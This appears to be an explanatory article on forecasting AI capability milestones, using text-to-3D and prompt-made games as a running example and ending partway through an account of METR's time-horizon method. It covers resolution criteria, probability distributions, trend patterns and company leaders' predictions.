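# Forecasting when AI will reach capability milestones, and whether progress is smooth or comes in bursts

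## What is a capability milestone, and what does a forecast of one say?

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence systems will be able to do particular things. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates to decide what to fund, build or prepare for. Some forecasters extend trends in measured performance, some survey researchers or pool many people's guesses on public websites, and some start from AI companies' stated plans. The abilities they forecast range from narrow ones, such as spelling words correctly inside a picture, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people in the field take to mean an AI that can do the bulk of human mental work.

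Each such target is a capability milestone, meaning something AI can do, described precisely enough that people can agree whether it has happened. The written test for deciding this is the resolution criterion. Most predictions in conversation and in the press lack one. An example is "ordinary users will generate detailed 3D assets from conversation." A 3D asset is a digital object, such as a chair, that a game can show from any side, and generating one from a written description is called text-to-3D. Two people can both believe this prediction while having in mind events many years apart.

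### From a loose claim to a question that someone can settle

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, hosted the question *Will a Non-Crappy 3D Objects Version of Dall-e be Published*, with a deadline of June 2024. DALL-E is OpenAI's image generator. The question's creator set some sensible rules: promotional pictures picked by the developers would not count, the sample of objects had to be large and random, and somebody outside the developing group had to be able to run the system. But the rules did not define "non-crappy". One trader kept posting new systems and asking how high the bar was. Another ran a system called MVDream on "an astronaut riding a horse" and found that the pictures of the object looked fine but the exported 3D file was very bad. On 4 August, two months after the deadline, a trader was still asking for a verdict.

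The forecasting platform Metaculus recommends a "clairvoyance test" in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which credit the test to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Under this test, someone who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. The term "non-crappy" fails the test, and ordinary words can fail it too. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on lab-grown meat that needed an arbiter five years later because nobody had defined "restaurant" or "regularly".

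The 3D claim would need to specify who the user is, what counts as "detailed", and how much computing time is allowed. The Manifold question's creator had tried OpenAI's early text-to-3D model Shap-E in a programming notebook, which most ordinary people wouldn't use. "Detailed" is harder to define, but the claim could use human work as the standard. Manifold's *By 2029, will an AI be able to generate Video Games* (2023) does this by requiring games comparable to those that mid-market studios had made by 2023. People could still disagree about what counts as "comparable", but the comparison games already exist. Without a limit on computing time, almost any system would qualify. One Manifold trader got good objects from a system that had to run overnight on his or her computer.

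Whether a model reaches a milestone can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions within three years. As Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the test had five prompts, including a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, and ten images for each. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. Suppose a model gets any given image right one time in ten, independently of the others. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of passing three or more prompts is about 77%. With only one try per prompt, the same model would pass the test less than 1% of the time.

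Whether a milestone counts as reached can also depend on who judges it. Alexander declared victory after three months, counting three successes. Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company, had his staff look at the same images, and they counted one. In January 2024 Chen's team looked at newer models and counted two. A model first got all five in June 2025, and the judge the two bettors had named at the start agreed. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a crowd forecast of 90% on a question that resolved No. The question depended on whether Chen was satisfied, so forecasters had to predict how strict he would be as well as how the technology would progress. Some question writers prefer a group of judges, and *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council" for questions that need subjective judgement.

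Put together, a version of the 3D claim that people could settle might read:

> By 31 December 2028, will at least 80 of 100 objects pass this test? Twenty adults who have never used 3D modelling software are each asked to make five objects. An organiser picks what they must make at random from a public list. They use one publicly available product, give it instructions in plain language, and have 30 minutes and $5 per object. They may retry as often as they like but submit one result for each object. Three professional game artists inspect each object, mixed in with human-made ones, without knowing which is which. An object passes if two of the three would put it in a game without repairs.

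Every number in the milestone's definition is arbitrary, and changing any of them changes the date. A budget of five cents or a limit of one attempt, for example, could make the date considerably later.

A precise test can also fail to measure what people cared about. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander met the specific terms of the bet but disputes that AI had thereby mastered the composition of images. Alexander's own post gives Marcus some support, since it shows the winning model making mistakes on a longer prompt. Precise definitions may also systematically produce earlier forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasting platforms have to narrow "AGI" to something checkable, that narrower targets are easier to reach, and that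 platform dates are therefore probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. A precise question is still better to forecast, but anyone quoting the date needs to read the full question first.

### Three dates

The draft question above specifies a product open to the public because loose predictions merge three dates: the first demonstration, the first product on sale, and routine use by people without training. When Nvidia showed its text-to-3D system LATTE3D, traders on Manifold noted that it came with only demos and gave outsiders no way to make an object, so it had reached the first date but not the second. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives another example: "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those events come months apart.

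The gaps can be far longer. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the existence of a capability from its deployment and its measurable effects on society. They cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. They warn against assuming such a lag for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A 3D tool that runs in a web browser could go from sale to mass trial just as quickly, though the people who try it may not still be using it a year later. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

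A named product can also lag behind the field. Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) required the image generator Midjourney to spell "Pizza" correctly in at least 10 of 20 images. The question resolved No, even though other AIs could already do this well, as one trader complained.

### A forecast is a spread of probability over dates

A forecast of a milestone should be a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each year the milestone might arrive and a probability that it never does. The single year in a headline is usually the median of that distribution, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have happened. An 80% interval is a range of dates that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the event, normally with a 10% chance on each side.

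These intervals tend to be lopsided, because an event can arrive only a little sooner than expected but much later. In 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel estimated when the United States would end hostilities with Iran, assuming it had put more than 1,000 troops on the ground. The central estimate was 12 August 2026, and the 80% interval ran from 24 May 2026, less than three months earlier, to 3 June 2030, nearly four years later.

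In a lopsided distribution, the most likely single year (the mode) usually falls before the median, so comparing one forecast's mode with another's median can mislead. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers compared its old modal year with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group had changed its mind, but the change should be measured from median to median. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

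A conditional forecast gives the probability of something on the assumption that something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that includes one, with an unusually complete resolution criterion. The AI must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the institute's own panel decides whether the criterion has been met. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

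It is easy to read that as "experts expect AGI in 2050." But the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Multiplying through gives the unconditional odds:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall 50% point therefore falls in the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may not describe any one person's view. Forecasts can also be conditional on what happens in the world. Sentinel's forecasters gave a median of 2039 for superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming that no government or company slows things down and no catastrophe intervenes. Someone who expects a slowdown would put the date later.

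### Benchmarks, the frontier and logarithmic scales

Researchers follow progress between milestones with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different AI systems can take the same test. The frontier is the best performance any system has reached by a given date. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint product of the model, the version of the test, the way testers prompt the model, the computing budget and the judge. The score can therefore change even when the model doesn't, so Costa wants every dated forecast to list all five. Benchmarks also become outdated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as outpaced by the progress they were built to measure.

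Debates about the pace of AI often use two general measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. The research group METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* counts 37 benchmarks in the index. A single score hides differences in how well a model does across fields. For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index in September 2026, with a score of 166, though the model led on mathematics and not on software engineering.

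Time horizons have grown so much that most graphs of them use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by the same factor in every equal period follows an exponential trend, which is a straight line on this scale, with a slope set by the doubling time. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so a doubling time of seven months gives a factor of about 3.3. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the time horizons of recent models double every three and a half months, which gives a factor of roughly ten and a line twice as steep as the one for seven months.

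### Smooth progress, jumps, trend breaks, lulls and bursts

A measure for the running example could be the number of separate parts that the best text-to-3D system can assemble correctly from one description. The figures below are invented. In each row, the number doubles every year at first.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
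| Jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Trend break | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Lull, then burst | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

Progress is smooth when the measurements stay close to one trend. A jump is a one-off rise above the earlier trend, usually measured in years of earlier progress. Here the system reaches 32 parts in year 4 instead of year 5, so the jump is worth one year, and the old doubling then resumes. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate. In the example, the number quadruples annually from year 3 onwards. A lull is a period of much slower improvement than the longer trend, and a burst is a short period of much faster improvement. In the last row, the number stays flat for two years, then rises eightfold in one, and by year 5 it has returned to the level expected from steady doubling.

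These patterns are much harder to tell apart as they happen than in a finished table. In year 4, the jump and the trend break have produced identical numbers. A forecaster who wants to know when systems will manage 100 parts should answer year 6 if it is a jump and year 5 if it is a trend break, but can't yet know which it is. In the lull row, the same forecaster might conclude in year 4 that progress had stopped, though the system passes 100 three years later, on the original schedule. With real data, different measures can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of AI capability, but a single straight line best fitted the fourth, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could have missed a break.

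The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of measure. On an ordinary graph the smooth row rises steeply at the end, because the final year adds 64 of the 127 parts gained in total. On a logarithmic graph it is a straight line. For a studio that can only use objects of 100 parts or more, the same row is seven readings of "useless" followed by one of "works". Similarly, people usually plot METR's data as a steady doubling of time horizons, but MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's work as evidence of surges, in which models go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years.

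## What was predicted about making 3D assets and games by conversation, and what can users now make?

Text-to-3D started as a research demonstration in 2022. As of late 2026, several companies sell it by subscription, and a few tools turn one sentence into a small playable game. Executives at chip, game and software companies forecast parts of this along the way, usually while selling products that depended on it. Their forecasts are easier to judge if you know roughly how the technology works, because "describe it and get it in 3D" covers abilities that arrived years apart.

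### Why 3D trailed images

Image generators produce a grid of coloured dots, but 3D objects have no equally obvious format. Games use a mesh, a surface built from triangles with colours and textures laid over it. Meshes suit artists and game software but not neural networks, which learn by making many tiny adjustments. A network can move the corner of a triangle slightly, but it can't partly join two corners. Adobe Research's *The breakthrough research behind Adobe Substance 3D Viewer’s new Text to 3D* (2025) describes two newer formats that record colour and light at points in space instead. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores this information in a small neural network, and Gaussian splatting stores it as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Both can reproduce fur and leaves, which meshes handle badly. But most games still need a mesh, so the result must be converted to one.

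Training data was the other shortage. Image generators learned from enormous collections of captioned pictures on the web, and nobody had anything similar for 3D. Few people make 3D models even now. MakerWorld, a site where owners of 3D printers share designs, had about 50 million registered users at the end of 2025, but only some 300,000 active creators and nearly two million good models, according to *GPT-6要“吃掉”3D公司* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

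Photographs can't fully replace 3D data. Stef Corazza, who led work on generative AI at the game platform Roblox, gave an example in Sequoia Capital's *Roblox’s Stef Corazza*. If a person in a picture has one arm behind their back, the picture doesn't show what that hand looks like, but a 3D model of the person includes the hand.

### From borrowed image models to models trained on 3D

In *DreamFusion* (2022), Poole and colleagues got round the data shortage by using an existing image model as the teacher. Their method, score distillation sampling, starts with a shapeless 3D scene, described by a set of numbers θ, and repeats a short loop:

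1. Choose a camera position and render a picture x of the scene from there.
2. Add random noise ε to the picture.
3. Feed the noisy picture and the written description to the image model, which estimates the noise.
4. Adjust θ slightly, so that the next picture looks more like a plausible image of the description.

*Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (2023) gives the gradient, which sets the direction of the adjustment, as:

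> ∇L = E[ w(t) × (ε̂ − ε) × ∂x/∂θ ]

Here ε̂ is the image model's estimate of the noise, t measures how much noise the method added, w(t) is a weight that depends on t, and E is an average over many random draws. The difference between ε̂ and ε tends to average out if the picture already fits the description. Otherwise, it indicates which pixels should change, and ∂x/∂θ converts that into changes to the scene. The method then moves θ a small step against the gradient.

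*DreamFusion* also illustrates the idea in two dimensions, using the prompt "a photo of a tree frog wearing a sweater" and a generator that can only draw symmetric pictures. The method then has to search for a symmetric picture that fits the prompt well. A 3D scene is a stricter constraint of the same kind, because every picture has to show the same object.

This removed the need for 3D training data, but it left two problems. The loop had to run from scratch for every object, which is why the Manifold trader in the previous section left a computer working overnight. The loop also checks one view at a time, so a character could end up with a face on both sides of its head. *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* tackled this second fault by adding a diffusion model that works on the 3D shape itself. (A diffusion model generates things by starting from noise and removing it in steps.)

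NeRFs and Gaussian splats originally needed hundreds of images of an object and a slow fitting process. Adobe Research sped this up by training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to turn one image or a handful directly into a 3D object. The network cuts each image into patches, processes them much as a language model processes words, and outputs pieces that form the object. Adobe then modified its image generator Firefly to draw an object from several angles, so a user could type a description and get a 3D model in seconds. Adobe announced this in January 2025 as a feature of its Substance 3D Viewer, with a mesh supplied alongside the splats.

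Reconstruction still depends on what the pictures show. From late 2024, companies released models that had learned shape from 3D data: Microsoft's TRELLIS in December 2024, Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0 in January 2025, Roblox's Cube in March and Meta's AssetGen 2.0 later that spring. *Introducing Meta 3D AssetGen 2.0* (Ranjan, Vedaldi and colleagues) describes one diffusion model, trained on a large collection of 3D assets, that produces the mesh and a second model that paints it. Roblox had an unusual advantage because its users had already built so much. In *Roblox CEO Talks AI Game Generation, Child Safety, And Virtual Cash Allowances* (Kantrowitz, 2025), chief executive David Baszucki lists hundreds of medieval castles and thousands of cars and dragons. Corazza said that the overwhelming majority of creators had agreed to let Roblox train on their work.

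These models removed much of the guesswork about hidden sides, and developers have since concentrated on detail. 量子位 reports that version 7.1 from Meshy, one of the larger text-to-3D companies, doubled the resolution of its shapes from 2,048 to 4,096 steps in each dimension. On Meshy's own benchmark, its version 7 scored 59.8% for surface detail, against roughly 49% to 55% for competitors. These scores deserve some suspicion because Meshy wrote the test and sells the winning model, but the improvement over its previous model, which scored 52.7%, is modest enough to be believable.

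### Language models that build with code

A short program can also describe a bookcase by specifying the number of shelves, their spacing and the material. Language models can write such programs, and a user can then ask for two more shelves without regenerating the whole object. The Next Web's *Roblox gives its AI assistant the ability to plan, build, and test* described Roblox's plans for such objects in April 2026. Roblox had started with help for programmers, releasing its Code Assist feature in March 2023. By autumn 2024, according to Corazza, people could make simple games by typing only ordinary language.

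Code removed another obstacle, which was that a game needs rules, controls and a sensible arrangement of objects as well as the objects themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can write scripts that operate Blender, a free 3D modelling program. 量子位 describes a house that Astra built in Blender, which then became a walkable scene in the game engine Unreal. It also describes a hospital corridor that one user made using only text prompts.

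Short geometric rules can describe walls, stairs and doors, but not hair or the folds of a cloak. When 量子位 gave the same picture of a blond swordsman to Astra and to Meshy, Meshy returned separate strands of hair and a recognisable leaf pattern on the shield, while Astra's figure had a solid helmet of hair and a body of simple blocks. The comparison used only one picture, and the article was very favourable to Meshy. Tripo AI's *The Road Ahead* (2026), a press release from a rival, also features a creator who found Astra's own models disappointing, but Tripo has the same reason as Meshy to publicise this. Still, the geometric explanation is technically plausible, and developers are already dividing the work accordingly. In 3AGameFactory, an open-source project from Peking University, a coding agent decides whether to generate each asset, build it from code or take it from a free library,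 and it sends the characters and important props to Meshy.

### What people without training can make

The closest thing to a test of the running example comes from a reviewer at the trade site 3DPrint.com who calls herself "a terrible designer". In 2025 she gave Meshy a photograph of her puppy, got a lumpy, eyeless model and gave up on AI modelling. She tried the same photograph again for *Meshy 7* in September 2026 and got a dog with four legs, one tail and a collar, although the first attempt added a leash that wasn't in the photo. She touched up the colours and printed the model. The print was recognisably her dog, though its fur was uneven and its teeth were rather abstract.

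Much of this did happen in conversation. Meshy's AI agent asks what style the user wants, shows a flat picture for approval, and only then makes the 3D model. A subscription costs $20 a month. But the reviewer spent nearly an hour trying to get the agent to correct her height relative to her husband's in a model of a wedding photo, twice what the draft question in the previous section allows for a whole object. In another model, the word "Academy" was correct in the flat picture but misspelled in 3D. Meshy had given her extra credits for the review, and she started from photographs, which carry far more information than a sentence.

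In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) had 24 participants, mostly students who already used tools such as ChatGPT, make 3D environments of their choice using only words. They used Marble, a commercial product from World Labs, and talked through what they were doing. Participants had little trouble getting a theme or mood but found it much harder to control layout, scale and quantity. One asked for a single table, some sofas and three seated people at night, and the system didn't reliably produce that arrangement. Many found that small changes to a prompt had no predictable effect on the space, so they rewrote the whole prompt.

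Each world took about 8 to 16 minutes, though some took more than 30, and several participants couldn't find the controls for revising a prompt. Faster models and a better interface would fix those complaints. Pyae argues that the trouble with layout is more fundamental, because ordinary language is a poor way to specify space. That seems partly right, since people who commission furniture also send drawings. But Marble accepts other kinds of input, which participants couldn't use in the study, and it offered no way to move an object directly. The study is therefore better evidence of the limits of typing alone than of the limits of conversational tools, which can ask questions and show sketches.

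Games made by prompt have arrived faster than many people in the industry expected. In July 2026 Roblox (2026) announced Build, a part of its mobile app that makes games from a description, and looked forward to a time when any of its 132 million daily users could produce the next hit. The Next Web's *Roblox launches Build* reports that testing began in New Zealand on 28 July. A journalist for Pocket Tactics' *I just AI-generated an entire Roblox game at RDC 2026* (2026) asked Build for a cyberpunk farming game with characters to befriend. Within ten to fifteen minutes it made a basic game with six characters and a six-plot neon farm, but it reduced the open city in the request to one small building.

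By the end of October, more than 500,000 people in New Zealand, Singapore, Serbia and Thailand had tried Build and published over 70,000 games, according to Roblox figures in Centrum.cz's *Roblox hlásí přes 70 tisíc her vytvořených pomocí AI* (2026). Most Build games are simple, either 2D or with 3D graphics but movement along a flat path. PlayGround.ru's *Roblox хвастается "взрывом контента" благодаря ИИ* adds that over 75% of the users had never opened Roblox Studio, the company's conventional developer tool, so Build's users are largely the untrained people the running example is about.

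The 70,000 games published with Build in its first three months work out at one for every seven people who tried the tool. In autumn 2024 Corazza put the number of games and other experiences published on Roblox at roughly 90,000 a day, so by his figure fewer games were published with Build in three months than games and experiences on Roblox in one ordinary day. But the test covered four smaller markets, and at the New Zealand launch only users aged 16 and over could publish to the world, as Сизов (2026) explains in *Roblox запускає функцію створення ігор на базі штучного інтелекту*. Roblox didn't say how many of the 70,000 games kept any players.

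Outside Roblox, hobbyists use general-purpose language models to make games. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* reported in August 2026 on playable shooters that people had made by prompting Claude Opus 5 or DeepSeek, many of them close to "Call of Duty" or "Counter-Strike". Axios notes that the models mostly manage remakes of existing games, and that anything that looks original can take many expensive rounds of prompting. The most striking example in Tripo AI's release fits this pattern. A user who says he is neither a developer nor a designer made a fan version of "World of Warcraft" in 90 minutes with three prompts.

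### Repairs after generation

A game has to light, bend and redraw an asset dozens of times a second, so the asset's underlying structure matters as much as its looks. Bohan Zeng, who leads 3AGameFactory, told 量子位 that there is still a wide gap between assets that look right and assets that work, and that many faults only show up once an object is in a playable scene.

Size is the easiest fault to measure. The Tribune's *AI 3D Generator Workflow for 3D Printing and Game Assets* (2026), a paid release promoting Meshy, says that Meshy's output can reach nearly 600,000 faces, while Roblox allows 20,000 triangles in a single mesh. A user starting from the maximum would have to delete about 97% of the faces. Meshy advises that dense meshes can often lose 80% to 90% of their faces without visible change, but even a 90% cut would leave this mesh at about three times Roblox's limit. Users who know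 about the problem can avoid it by generating at a lower resolution.

For 3D printing, the polygon count hardly matters, but the surface has to be closed. Generated meshes often have holes, faces pointing the wrong way, or edges that more than two faces share, and printing software can't determine the inside and outside of such meshes. Automatic repair tools fix many of these defects, which may be why the 3DPrint.com reviewer barely mentions them.

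Characters are harder because somebody has to rig them, or fit a skeleton inside the mesh so that they can move. An elbow will crumple when it bends unless the mesh faces around it are arranged in suitable loops. Developers are trying to generate better structure from the start. Meshy's experimental T2 model produces the corners and connections of a mesh directly, within a set limit on the number of faces. Tripo says its P2.0 model outputs the four-sided faces that animators prefer, in separable parts.

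Studios have found uses for imperfect assets. The Chinese game company 37 Interactive Entertainment generates heads and limbs separately, then has artists assemble and refine them. 量子位 reports that the company saves 30% to 40% of the sculpting work at the base-model stage on complex projects, and that modelling some simple assets now takes about two and a half days instead of five. These savings are useful, given that one outsourcing firm quotes $300 to more than $2,000 for a stylised prop. But a trained person still does more than half the work, so a partly finished model may be worth very little to someone who can't do the rest.

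In a survey that Сизов cites, 52% of game developers thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry. The lead developer of "Bee Swarm Simulator", who draws every bee in the game himself, told Pocket Tactics at Roblox's conference that he welcomed AI help with engineering but worried that AI art would make designers irrelevant.

### What company leaders predicted

In March 2024 a journalist asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, how far away a world was in which "every pixel is generated at real-time frame rates". In such a world, AI would produce a game's pictures directly, moment by moment, instead of software drawing them from meshes. Huang, whose company sells the chips that would do this, said that "within the next five to ten years, somewhere in between, it's largely the case", according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX off, AI on* (2024). He argued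 that a technology's S-curve, its path from slow start to rapid growth to levelling off, lasts no more than a decade once the technology becomes practical, and that this one was probably two years in.

In autumn 2024, while Roblox was developing its own AI tools, Corazza said he expected AI to redraw a game's graphics in any style as a final step, without changing the underlying shapes. He said that "in five years, this will be the way games will be built", with high-end phones able to run it. Baszucki was more careful about timing. When Kantrowitz asked him in March 2025 how soon people could make whole Roblox games from a prompt, he replied, "We're not that far away from that." Asked whether it would come the next year, he said "I won't say when", but he promised 3D object generation within the quarter, which had less than three weeks left.

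When Meta announced AssetGen 2.0, it promised to give the model to creators on its Horizon platform "later this year" and to generate entire scenes "in the coming months". In October 2025 Logan Kilpatrick wrote that "everyone is going to be able to vibe code video games" by the end of that year. Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain-language instructions. BGR's *Coding Video Games With A Prompt* (2025) notes that Kilpatrick was lead product manager of Google AI Studio, which had launched a vibe-coding feature that same weekend.

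Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, has been the best-known sceptic of making games and 3D models by prompt. In November 2025 he argued that game shops should drop their AI labels because nearly all future games would involve AI. But in June 2026 he said in PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney on the future of games* (2026) that there was "nothing like a prompt-to-game solution" in prospect that anyone expected to work, and that "giving a computer a prompt and having it spit out a mesh" would not create good art. Epic sells the Unreal engine and runs a marketplace for 3D models, so it has a commercial interest in AI assisting developers rather than replacing their tools. In August 2026 the investor Matt Shumer, who had devised a popular method for prompting games, told Axios that if something is "kind of possible today, in a year, it's going to be nailed."

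The table shows how far each predicted capability had progressed by the end of October 2026, using the three dates from the previous section.

| Speaker | What they described | Due | Demonstration | Product | Routine use without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, March 2024 | Every pixel generated live | 2029–2034 | Yes, with faults | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Corazza, autumn 2024 | AI redraws games' graphics as standard | Autumn 2029 | Yes, early | Not yet due | Not yet due |
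| Baszucki, March 2025 | Whole 3D games from a prompt | No date | Yes, for simple games | Trial in four countries | Unknown |
| Meta, spring 2025 | Asset generator for Horizon creators | End of 2025 | Yes | Too vague to judge | Not claimed |
| Kilpatrick, October 2025 | Everyone able to vibe code games | End of 2025 | Yes | Yes, for small games | Unknown |
| Sweeney, June 2026 | No working prompt-to-game tool in prospect | No date | Exists for simple games | Trial in four countries | Unknown |
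| Shumer, August 2026 | Anything half-possible "nailed" in a year | August 2027 | Depends on the task | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Huang's forecast can't be proved wrong before 2034, but its reasoning can be examined now. He counted the ten years from about 2022 and gave ChatGPT as his example of AI that was already practical. By his own rule, the ten years should start when real-time graphics become practical, and ChatGPT's usefulness for text is weak evidence of when that would happen. His numbers are also slightly inconsistent. A ten-year curve that was two years old in 2024 would reach its middle in 2027, not 2029 as he said, and end in 2032.

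There has been progress towards what Corazza described. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can generate a scene from text and let a user explore it live. But 量子位 says that systems which generate worlds purely as video still struggle with consistency, so an object left on a table may have moved or vanished when the player comes back. Meshy's new Mora system avoids this by fixing the room and its contents in 3D and using a video model to draw the picture on top. Mora is close to what Corazza described, and it arrived as an experiment about two years into his five-year forecast. It is still unclear whether most developers will work this way by 2029.

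In the Tom's Hardware report, Jarred Walton doubted that anyone would type a simple request for a realistic pirate game and instantly get an enjoyable one on their own PC within ten years, or perhaps even twenty. That prediction still holds, partly because it requires the game to be instant, enjoyable and made on the user's own PC. He also found it easy to imagine that in ten years AI tools would make models, levels and code in minutes. Build was doing that for simple games less than two and a half years later.

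Baszucki's promise about objects was really a product announcement, and it came true that same month when Roblox released the first version of Cube. His remark about whole games had no date, so it could not have been proved wrong. The public trial of Build started sixteen months later, but it fell short of the immersive 3D environment for many players that he had discussed with Kantrowitz, because most of its games are 2D. The headline of Washenko (2026), *Roblox will offer AI-generated game creation on mobile later this year*, could also have given readers the wrong date. It was true for New Zealand within two weeks, but Roblox plans to test Build in the United States in December and launch it globally in 2027.

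Meta set a deadline for rolling out AssetGen 2.0 but didn't say how many Horizon creators had to receive it, so giving it to even a dozen would meet the promise. For whole scenes, Meta researchers published WorldGen in 2025. Pyae describes it as a system that produces 3D worlds people can walk through, with control over layout and scale. WorldGen was a research demonstration, though, and there is little evidence of the big change Meta had spoken of in what its users could create.

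Kilpatrick's prediction had the tightest deadline, and whether it came true depends almost entirely on what counts as a game. Seven months before Kilpatrick wrote it, Kantrowitz had asked Claude for a game about a journalist hunting for scoops and played the result. If that counts, Kilpatrick was predicting something that had already happened. If he meant that anyone could make games other people would want to play, the prediction failed. Roblox, which had invested far more in the idea than most companies, was still running limited trials ten months after his deadline.

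Sweeney's statement looked wrong within weeks if "prompt-to-game" includes a neon farm game with six plots. Roblox announced Build the next month and clearly expected it to work. Sweeney was probably thinking of the games that Epic's customers make, and no tool in the 2026 evidence comes close to producing one of those from a prompt. Roblox does say that two games made almost entirely with AI reached its top twenty by number of simultaneous players in the third quarter. It doesn't say how experienced their makers were or how many prompts they used, so skilled developers may have used AI to work quickly, which is what Sweeney said it was good for. He was less dismissive of AI for making assets than his line about meshes suggests. In the same interview, he called AI a path to affordable, unique objects that no library sells and no scanner could capture.

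Shumer's rule of thumb will be hard to judge even in August 2027, because he named no task. One fair test would be to repeat the requests that led users to report faults in 2026, such as wrong heights, misspelled signs and meshes too heavy for Roblox, and see whether they work a year later. The puppy photograph is the only such before-and-after comparison here, and it only partly supports him. The result went from useless to decent in about a year, but the reviewer still wouldn't call it as good as human art.

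Some entries in the table are "unknown" because companies publish how many people try a tool and how many things they make with it, but seldom how many come back. Meshy says its annual recurring revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million in under two years, which suggests repeated use. But 量子位 attributes most of today's revenue to helping people with 3D work, and mentions game artists, modellers and designers, whose jobs already involve such work. Roblox could settle the question for games by publishing its retention figures, which it must already have because it ranks games by how well they keep their players.

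## How is a measured trend turned into a date?

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend pick a quantity that has risen steadily, fit a line to its past values, decide what value would amount to the milestone, and calculate when the line will reach it. They have to show more of their working than most of the company leaders in the previous section, who gave dates without explaining how they got them. The best-known trend extrapolations use METR's time horizons.

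### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take seconds. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

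METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times), which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR converted the automatic score for each attempt into a pass or a fail.

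Models pass fewer of the longer tasks. METR fits a curve to this decline, separately for each model:

> P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit the model's results best. If a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is exactly 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In a note from March 2026, METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate p:

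> horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives the longest horizon in the series METR maintained until May 2026 as 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, since 17.4 × 0.25^(1/0.8) is roughly 3.1. The 17.4-hour figure is uncertain because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks.

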